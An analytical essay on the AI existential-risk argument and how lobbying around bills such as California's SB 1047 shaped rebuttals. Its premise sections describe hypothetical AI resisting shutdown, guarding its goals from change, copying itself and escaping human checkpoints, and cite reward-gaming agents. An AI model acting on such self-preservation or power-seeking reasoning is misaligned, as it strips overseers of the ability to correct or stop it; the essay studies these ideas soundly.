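# How policy fights since 2023 changed the rebuttals to AI risk arguments

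## The argument for AI catastrophe and how it reached lawmakers

Some computer scientists and philosophers think that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The idea predates today's chatbots. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated two theses about machine motives that later writers built on, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument as a list of premises and gave each a rough probability. From 2023 the idea spread beyond the specialist literature into open letters, a summit of governments and American state bills, and critics responded.

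Some of those critics thought the danger was imaginary, while others didn't dispute the danger but disliked what governments proposed to do about it. To tell the two groups apart, readers need to understand the argument clearly.

### Five premises

The argument comes in many versions. In outline it runs:

- P1: AI that far exceeds humans at most strategic tasks is feasible and may come fast.
- P2: It may have goals that its makers did not intend.
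- P3: Most such goals make power and resistance to shutdown useful.
- P4: Human oversight and institutions would fail to stop it.
- P5: The result would be extinction or permanent disempowerment.

For P1, Carlsmith had in mind systems that combine three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. Their model of the world is accurate enough to include what they would gain by holding power over people. P1 also includes a claim that Carlsmith treated as a separate premise, that companies and states would have strong incentives to build such systems.

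"May come fast" is a further claim. In 1965 I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its reconstruction of the argument. Carlsmith relied on it much less. A good case against an explosion therefore weakens the 2025 version but leaves Carlsmith's mostly intact, although a slower rise would also give people more time to react, which bears on P4.

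P2 is usually called misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. It was his reply to the common objection that a clever enough machine would see that unintended goals are foolish or wrong. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so to argue that misalignment is likely, proponents turn to how developers train AI. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, collects some of the usual examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts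 that such small failures, many of them in very simple systems, are much of a guide to catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the problem is general. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they compare AI training to evolution, which favoured humans who enjoyed sweet, energy-rich food but produced humans who invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

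P3 rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that the same means are useful for very different final goals. An agent can't pursue its goal once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom argued that an agent similarly has a reason to protect its current goals from change, because its future self will pursue them only if it still has them. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technology, since nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

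P4 would be false if people could catch the problem in time, switch the system off or overpower it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI can copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. They compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that anyone would expect to win even though nobody can predict its moves.

P5 combines two outcomes, extinction and disempowerment. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, whereas Carlsmith's argument ends in disempowerment, which people might survive. He included a separate premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a critic could deny even that premise, for instance because our posthuman successors might be wiser than we are.

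Carlsmith stated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. In the same way, the chance that all five hold is a product:

$$\Pr(P_1)\times\Pr(P_2\mid P_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(P_5\mid P_1,\dots,P_4)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five factors is 80%. Their product is about 33%. If a critic lowers one factor to 20%, the product drops to about 8%. An objection can therefore greatly lower the estimate without refuting any part of the argument. Carlsmith estimated the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of disaster, which they call the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

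### The misuse route

A separate argument is that AI could help people who already want to cause mass casualties, which doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own. For such an attack to succeed, the AI has to give real help to someone who would otherwise fail, that person has to get materials and make them work, and safeguards and defences have to miss the attempt.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues used an AI system for designing medicines to design poisons instead. It generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than the known ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes helping non-experts make existing weapons from helping experts make new ones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,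 2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. According to the same report, it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold those novices back.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Deliberate misuse belongs in the first three categories. P1 to P5 belong in the fourth or, where people die as a side effect of some other project, the fifth. Rebutting one of these two arguments does not rebut the other. The misuse argument would survive proof that AI will never have goals of its own, and P2 would survive evidence of strong laboratory barriers.

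### From open letters to legislation

The events that turned this into a matter for governments fit on a short list.

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, issues the pause letter.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issues its one-sentence extinction statement.
- November 2023: governments meet at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announce the first safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.
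- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies take precautions against catastrophe.
- 2025: California and New York enact laws on the most capable models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
- July to September 2026: new calls to slow development.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The page shows 31,810 signatures. The letter gives its reasons as questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and losing control of civilisation, so only part of it concerns the catastrophe argument. It comes close to stating P1 when it says AI was becoming "human-competitive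 at general tasks", and P4 when it complains that nobody can reliably control these systems. P3 is absent from the body, though a note cites Carlsmith. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, so critics could oppose its policies as well as dispute its prediction.

The extinction statement is even barer, with no premises or proposals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people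 found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that something succinct might open up discussion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which came from the same organisation at about the same time, lists three premises and describes them as "plausible but not certain".

Bengio moved quickly from signing the pause letter to advising governments. He signed on 29 March 2023, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. After Bletchley, he chaired the international report that the governments there had requested. Their joint declaration listed both misuse and "issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI.

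In California the argument reached lawmakers by a more personal route. Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that someone asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, Scott Wiener, and that months later she heard Wiener had taken it to heart. Wiener had also attended salons in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists talked about the future of AI. The Center for AI Safety became one of the bill's three sponsors. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it. Alexander drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, so his judgments of its opponents deserve some caution. His account of what the supporters feared is more reliable, and he gives bioterrorism as an example. He recalls that in 2010 people like him worried only about runaway superintelligence, but by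 2024 they also worried about people misusing AI.

The demands have since grown. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

### Five kinds of objection

The sentences below are invented, but each could appear in a trade association's letter to a state senator opposing a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

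| Invented sentence | Kind | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Language models absorb human values along with human language, so better models will want what we want." | Premise-level objection | A reason to think that a stated premise of the catastrophe argument (here P2) or of the misuse route is false or improbable |
| "No one has shown that AI could cause extinction, and no one can put a number on it." | Evidence objection | The claim that a risk is unproven or beyond quantifying, without a reason to think it low |
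| "While the committee debates science fiction, biased software is refusing people loans." | Priority objection | The claim that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms |
| "The loudest warnings come from companies that would love to see their small rivals regulated away." | Motive objection | The claim that those who warn of extinction gain by warning |
| "Compliance would cost start-ups millions, and this is a job for Congress." | Policy objection | The claim that a measure is costly, unworkable, premature or the wrong government's business, whatever the size of the risk |

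An objection is premise-level if accepting it makes any of P1 to P5, or any step of the misuse route, less likely. Biased software may well be refusing people loans, and compliance may well cost millions, but neither changes the chance of catastrophe.

Thorstad's treatment of P3 passes the test. He grants P3's claim that power would be useful for many goals, but disputes a further claim the argument needs, that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

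Objections about evidence are harder to classify. If signs of misalignment should have appeared by now and have not, their absence counts against P2, so a critic who argues this is objecting to a premise. Saying only that nothing has been proved does not challenge a premise. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, falls in between. It calls the thesis unproven because it is still open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. This identifies P2 and P4 as the premises in doubt but does not give a reason to think either is false. Such doubts can still matter a great deal to lawmakers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful rules and waiting may leave society exposed.

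Questioning motives is a stronger objection to the extinction statement than to Carlsmith's argument. The statement gave no premises, so readers had to rely on the signatories' authority, and it is fair to ask what the signatories stood to gain. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's premises, and his motives have no bearing on whether they are true.

The five kinds are not ranked by quality. A careful estimate of a bill's costs can rightly settle a vote, and a premise-level objection can be silly. Priority objections can also be structured arguments. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one as the Distraction Argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk encourages investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and draws companies' framing and legislators' proposals towards future AI, and that if it does all this, it distracts from the harm AI causes now. The researchers look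 for evidence that the talk caused the investment, find none, and suggest that ChatGPT explains both. People can attack or defend every step of this argument without discussing P1 to P5.

Real texts mix these kinds of objection, sometimes in a single statement. Swoboda and colleagues quote an April 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the destruction of humanity by AI very unlikely and speculative. She said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, and that the focus on extinction draws attention from what matters now. The last remark is a priority objection, but the remark about our values denies P2 and is the one a defender of the argument would have to answer.

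## Why a pending decision produces counter-arguments, and of which kind

Mitchell denied P2 in one sentence of an interview. Answering the whole argument as carefully as Carlsmith stated it would take a critic months of reading and writing, which someone has to pay for.

### A rebuttal as a public good

A careful rebuttal is close to what economists call a public good, something people can enjoy without paying for it. In an invented example, if a rebuttal takes $50,000 worth of its author's time and is worth $10 to each of 100,000 readers, the readers together gain $1 million, but the author, as one of those readers, gains only $10. Some people will still write rebuttals out of curiosity or irritation, but fewer than readers would like.

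Governments have a similar problem. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that officials' private reasons to do research may not match the public's interest in having it done. He says the economist Gordon Tullock despaired of any real solution in a 1971 article, *Public Decisions as Public Goods*.

People who think P1 to P5 are probably true believe that everyone's lives, including their own, are at stake, which is reason enough to write, donate and hire. People who think the catastrophe argument is wrong lose little by ignoring it. Supporters would therefore probably have written more than critics before governments took an interest, even if the argument were unsound. The relative length of the two reading lists is poor evidence for or against the argument.

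Replying to the argument takes more work because it has many versions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and have an obvious interest in the dispute, but the complaint is partly fair. Carlsmith's list of premises makes replying easier, but a critic who refutes it may still be told that Yudkowsky and Soares's version survives.

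### What a pending decision changes

A pending bill gives some people a private reason to write counter-arguments, and those people are often few and well organised. The economist Mancur Olson thought the economics of organisation favours particular groups over the wider public, according to a Cato Institute review of a book on lobbying. For example, five companies that each expect to lose millions can hire a lawyer together more easily than a million people who each expect to lose a few dollars.

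A simple model shows what such a group will write. It produces an argument *a* when

$$\Delta p(a)\times S > c(a)$$

Here $S$ is the stake, meaning how much better off the group would be if the decision went its way. $\Delta p(a)$ is how much the argument raises the chance of that outcome, and $c(a)$ is what the group spends on the argument plus any damage to its reputation. If the group can press only one argument, it picks the one with the largest surplus, $\Delta p(a)\times S - c(a)$. When no decision is pending, $S$ is zero and every argument has a negative surplus.

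Suppose a trade group would save $100 million (an invented figure) if a state bill on frontier models failed. It could send a letter about compliance costs or commission a brief arguing that P2 is improbable.

| | Letter on compliance costs | Brief against P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Rise in the chance that the bill fails | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected gain | $2 million | $1 million |
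| Surplus | $1.95 million | $600,000 |

The letter is clearly the better choice, although the brief alone would also be worth more than it costs. If their effects were independent, the group should send both. But both are aimed at the same undecided legislators, and once the letter has won some of them over, the brief may add only 0.3 points, which is worth $300,000, less than the brief costs.

The result depends on the assumption that the brief moves fewer votes, so that assumption needs a defence. A legislator may support the bill because of the misuse route, and then even a perfect refutation of P2 would not change their vote. High compliance costs count against the bill whichever danger the legislator has in mind, and they let the legislator vote no without taking a position on the future of AI. The brief could also backfire by putting the word "extinction" into coverage of a bill that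 most voters had not heard of. And a lobbyist whose own chief executive had signed the extinction statement would look foolish calling P5 absurd.

The letter is both cheaper and more effective than the brief, so its surplus is larger at every stake. On these numbers, the letter becomes worth sending once the stake passes $2.5 million, and the brief, considered alone, becomes worth commissioning at $40 million. A more threatening bill therefore leads to more writing, but the letter remains the group's first choice.

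The brief's effect or its price has to change instead. Suppose the senators with the deciding votes announce that they support the bill only because they fear misaligned AI. The brief might then add 5 points, for a surplus of $4.6 million. It overtakes the letter at 2.35 points, so the group should commission it first. Or suppose a philosopher has already published a good paper against P2. Quoting it costs almost nothing, so even 0.3 points justifies a paragraph in the letter. This is one way lobbyists could end up using academic work they would never have paid for.

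The philosopher's own reasons are different. She has no stake in the bill, so the inequality as it stands says she should write nothing. Her rewards are publications, and the model needs a term for them:

$$\Delta p(a)\times S + R(a) > c(a)$$

$R(a)$ is the professional reward she gets for making argument *a*. Suppose a journal article against P2 is worth $60,000 to her career and costs $40,000 of her time, while a letter about compliance costs would take a weekend and do nothing for her career. With $S$ at zero, she writes the article and skips the letter, the reverse of the trade group's choice. She will probably finish the article after the vote. A bill can still raise $R$, because editors and funders may start to want papers on a subject that legislators are discussing, and a popular chatbot could have the same effect.

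### When competing advocates inform a legislator

Each side writes whatever suits it, but that might not matter if the two sides together tell the legislator everything relevant. Economists have studied this question for forty years, usually with persuasion games. In these games, as *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes them, sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what the buyers do. A seller can stay silent but can't lie.

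A sufficiently suspicious buyer may learn the truth even without competition. For example, a company may have tested its model for signs of misalignment and be free to publish or withhold the result. If the result is excellent, it publishes. A legislator who knows that the test took place will assume that a silent company's result is less than excellent, so a company with a merely good result also gains by publishing. The same reasoning applies to each lower result in turn, until only the worst stays hidden and everyone can guess it from the company's silence.

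Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this reasoning and competition between the parties can substitute for each other. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition. For one who is naive or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can make up for these shortcomings if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, an effective decision requires both competition and a sophisticated, sceptical decision-maker.

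State legislators voting on frontier models are rarely experts on the relevant variables, so how well the arguments get tested depends heavily on how opposed the two sides are. Supporters and opponents of a bill may fight hard over the vote without disagreeing about P2, which leaves the premise unexamined. Supporters have no reason to advertise its weak points, and opponents who expect to win on compliance costs have little reason to look for them.

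Later models suggest that competition can bring out more information, under favorable assumptions. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) found that greater competition tends to increase the information revealed, but their senders start with no private information and can choose any kind of investigation, including ones that closely track a rival's findings. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) reports that their result depends on this information environment. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Either side can reveal everything, so neither will accept a worse outcome than full revelation would give it, and under some conditions every equilibrium is fully revealing. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that two senders can both disclose everything even when absorbing information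 takes the reader effort.

Disclosure costs do more damage. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models senders who each have some chance of holding evidence. When disclosure is free, each sender discloses exactly what he would if he were alone, but when it is costly, each discloses less as others disclose more. Suppose the trade group holds a good study against P2 and hears that an independent expert will testify. The group believes its study, so it expects the testimony, on average, to move the legislator towards the study's conclusion anyway. It therefore gains less by paying to publish. This holds even when the other witness is an opponent, and the legislator can end up worse informed than with one witness.

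Kartik and colleagues found the reverse when hiding evidence costs money. Each sender then discloses more when others do. Their example is the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A trade association faces no such fine for leaving P3 unanswered. If the model is a fair guide, the association's silence doesn't show a legislator that it has no answer, since giving one may have cost more than it was worth.

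All this takes the evidence as given, but somebody has to produce it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the classic case for using partisans to do so. As Stephenson explains it, a neutral investigator weighs the evidence fairly but has a weak reason to look for it. If she finds one point for each side, the decision will be about the same as if she had found nothing, and her work is wasted. An advocate whose reward depends on winning has a stronger reason to look, because any evidence that helps her side makes the reward more likely. The drawback is that advocates sometimes suppress or distort evidence, and they may duplicate each other's work.

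The case for using advocates weakens when a decision needs two pieces of evidence that are useless on their own. Stephenson imagines a legislature that will abandon the status quo only if two findings point to the same new policy. He assigns the research for one finding to a supporter of policy A and for the other to a supporter of policy B. Neither does the research, because one finding can't persuade the legislature and each supporter knows that the other won't help. An opponent of every new policy doesn't have this problem, because the status quo stays in place if nobody does the research.

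*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts from a different belief about the facts. The more they disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, and the less of it she reveals. Someone certain that AI catastrophe is nonsense, or certain that it is coming, might therefore read a lot and give a legislator a selective account of it.

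None of these models fits the AI dispute exactly. They mostly assume evidence that the legislator can verify, like a laboratory result, but nobody can verify today whether a superintelligent system will care about human values. A legislator can check whether an argument is valid, but that takes time, and she may still doubt her own judgement.

Opponents also respond to each other. Lobbyists often visit legislators who already agree with them. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, proposed that groups do this mainly to undo the other side's lobbying, since a friendly legislator who hears only from opponents might change her mind. A group with this aim will rebut the arguments that legislators have heard. If a bill's supporters mostly talk about bioterrorism, as some supporters of California's SB 1047 did, then the first premise-level replies should address the misuse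 route and not P2 or P3.

### Three predictions

If the model is roughly right, the writing since 2023 should show three patterns:

1. More critical text appears near a decision than far from one.
2. Text meant to influence the decision leans towards policy objections.
3. Premise-level writing appears mainly where the decision turns on a premise, or where the author's rewards depend on rigour.

A general increase in counter-arguments since 2023 is weak evidence that pending decisions produce them, because ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject. The timing of letters about a particular bill is better evidence. If the pending decision prompts them, they should cluster around the bill's hearings and votes and become rare after the governor signs or vetoes it.

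For the second, it is useful to compare different texts by similar people. If the model is right, a professor who signs a letter against a bill will devote a larger share of it to costs and jurisdiction than she does in her own papers. The letters against SB 1047 are an obvious place to look. Many policy objections in those letters would not show that the signatories had no better arguments, because under the model, people with an excellent case against P2 would write the same letters.

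The third prediction is the easiest to excuse when it fails. If a lobbying brief discusses P3 at length, a defender of the model can always say that P3 must have mattered to somebody's vote. The prediction therefore needs evidence from outside the brief that the premise mattered, such as a legislator who named misalignment as the reason for her vote, or a government that made P4 the official question by asking a panel whether people could lose control of AI. Without such evidence, a trade group that paid for a careful attack on P3 would count against the model. So would philosophers who wrote about compliance costs instead of the premises.

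## Replies to the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026

The pause letter appeared in March 2023, almost a year before SB 1047 was introduced, so critics had no bill to oppose yet. Most of those who replied within weeks wanted governments to regulate AI companies, but for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

### The first replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, answered the pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* takes the letter's questions in turn and pairs each "speculative" harm with a "real" one. On propaganda, they argue that distributing disinformation has always been harder than writing it. They worry more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of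 them. On jobs, they object that GPT-4's scores on exams designed for humans are little evidence of its usefulness in the real world. On loss of control, they offer no argument and only complain that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources from pressing risks.

That is mainly a priority objection. The remark about exams comes close to P1, but it concerns GPT-4 and doesn't address what later systems might do. The pair also made a policy objection. They wrote that containment may suit nuclear weapons, but that language models are far cheaper to build and the know-how was already widespread. A GPT-3-class model could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They may well have been right that a moratorium wouldn't work. But anyone who already believed P1 to P3 would find this alarming, since models that nobody can contain make P4 more likely.

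Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models, also replied to the letter. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their statement on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary without arguing the point. They also questioned motives. They traced the letter to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, and described many academics in the field as financially beholden to Silicon Valley. One passage bears on P4. In it, they wrote that the race to build larger systems isn't preordained, because it consists of decisions that companies make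 for profit and that regulation can shape.

AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training of AI systems* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, objecting that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

The extinction statement contained no proposals, so Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, challenged the words "global priority". They conceded that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely. Their main argument is a dilemma for the signatories. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres. If runaway AI still needs a scientific advance nobody can anticipate, as the three thought most signatories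 believed, then harms already happening are more urgent.

The second half of the dilemma works only if P1 comes true slowly, an assumption the three attribute to the signatories but don't defend. It also leaves out the possibility that an advance nobody can anticipate might come soon and might take years to prepare for. Their other well-known point is that a "rogue human" with AI's help will be able to do any given harm much earlier than a rogue AI. This is a reason to take the misuse route more seriously, but it doesn't weaken P1 to P5. They also question the motives of the executives who signed, arguing that they were asking for rules that would entrench their own power.

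Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had signed the statement and regretted it within two days. Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should learn not to sign group statements. He expected to see any new security risks coming "long before they get here", and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that quite annoying machines would arrive well before belligerent ones. This is an objection to premise P4. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people will have the warning and the time that P4 supposes they will lack or waste.

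Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was openly writing about policy. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Shin (2023) reports that Andreessen said he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". His firm, a16z, advertised it as a counterpoint to a moral panic that was influencing AI policy. Much of the essay concerns the motives of those raising the alarm, whom he divides into "Baptists", who sincerely spread the panic, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

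He also denied P2. In a passage reproduced in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolution has primed to fight for survival. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investor, quotes his claim that AI "doesn't have goals" and complains that he says nothing else about the issue itself. That is slightly unfair, given the passage about evolution, but Andreessen's reasoning is weak. The chess engine Stockfish isn't alive and nothing primed it to fight for survival, yet it reliably works towards checkmate. P2 and P3 require AI to have goals only in that sense. To answer them, Andreessen would have to show that AI systems won't pursue aims in the wider world as steadily as Stockfish pursues them on a board.

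Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objects that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objects that this portrayal lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. It does not dispute any premise of the argument that AI could cause extinction. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the people warning about AI "Doomster Twitter" but still faults the editors for dismissing the danger "without engagement".

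The philosopher Huw Price wrote the most careful replies to the editorial, first in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) and then in a journal article, *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). In the article, he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He roughly estimates that commercial aviation has one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could cause human extinction. The editors gave no reason to think the risk was anywhere near that low.

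Price takes no side on whether the danger is real, so his argument supports none of P1 to P5. It is a good answer to the demand that people stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to the editors' first complaint. If doomsday talk does feed an arms race, it may raise the chance of a catastrophic war, and Price's low bar applies to that risk too.

### Three popular arguments

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the Distraction Argument and two others from press articles and interviews like these. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, but his affiliation is a reason to look at the choice of arguments too. None of the three is an argument against P2, which Mitchell denied.

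The Distraction Argument doesn't challenge P1 to P5, and Swoboda and colleagues judge it largely unsupported. One of its premises is that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the debate. They reply that executives dominated policy debates long before such talk, and that industries such as tobacco usually played down risks. They cite Newsom's signing of bills on deepfakes and his veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians hadn't lost sight of present harms.

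A defender could answer that the veto is odd evidence, because both houses of the legislature had already spent time on the bill and passed it. The researchers also concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, might do nothing against a takeover. A defender who can show that such trade-offs are large, for example in a particular agency's budget, would have a better argument than the one made in the press.

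The Argument from Human Frailty runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. Reducing those failings can therefore minimise the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If so, scenarios in which AI takes over need few resources of their own.

This argument bears on P4 because it says that people can work on the failings behind a catastrophe. It also applies to the misuse route, in which the failing is malice. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting ordinary failings would reduce many risks. They doubt the first step because researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender can call the lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from technology counts as human frailty and the premise becomes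 trivial. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the last step, because finding out which failings matter may require studying the takeover scenarios.

The defender would probably do best to drop the first step and argue about how to spend money. Better security around dangerous tests would help in many scenarios, including takeover, so the next million dollars might do more good there than in research on superintelligence. This argument needs a cost estimate, which Swoboda and colleagues ask for in a footnote.

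The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument addresses P4 more directly:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. They include the decision to build it, the handover of the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.

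The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe. Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, gave the simplest version in 2016 when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version, adding that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because it would at first depend on them for energy and chips. This argument uses P3's reasoning against P5, and it holds until machines can run the economy without people.

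Swoboda and colleagues think anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could make money in financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone reached the off switch. They find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build one, more promising. But developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competition discourages them from holding back. No laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

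A defender can fairly object that this reply assumes a finished superintelligence, which by definition outthinks people at almost everything. If Schneier is right about gradual progress, people will reach some of the checkpoints while AI is still weak enough to stop. Several weak checkpoints can also provide strong protection together. If people had an even chance of stopping the threat at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But their independence is doubtful, because the same commercial pressure or the same deception could defeat people at every one. The conclusion of the reconstructed argument is also only that people *can* intervene, which is compatible with P4, the claim that they would fail.

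### Testing the distraction claim

One version of the distraction claim, that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms, is easy to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

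One group read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened. The table shows the main effects of the catastrophic headlines, with P values, corrected for multiple tests, in brackets.

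| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (0.00) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign of distraction from immediate risks was a drop of 0.42 points in their perceived impact in Study 2. The drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's estimate and its uncorrected P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. In every group of Study 3, people rated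 AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

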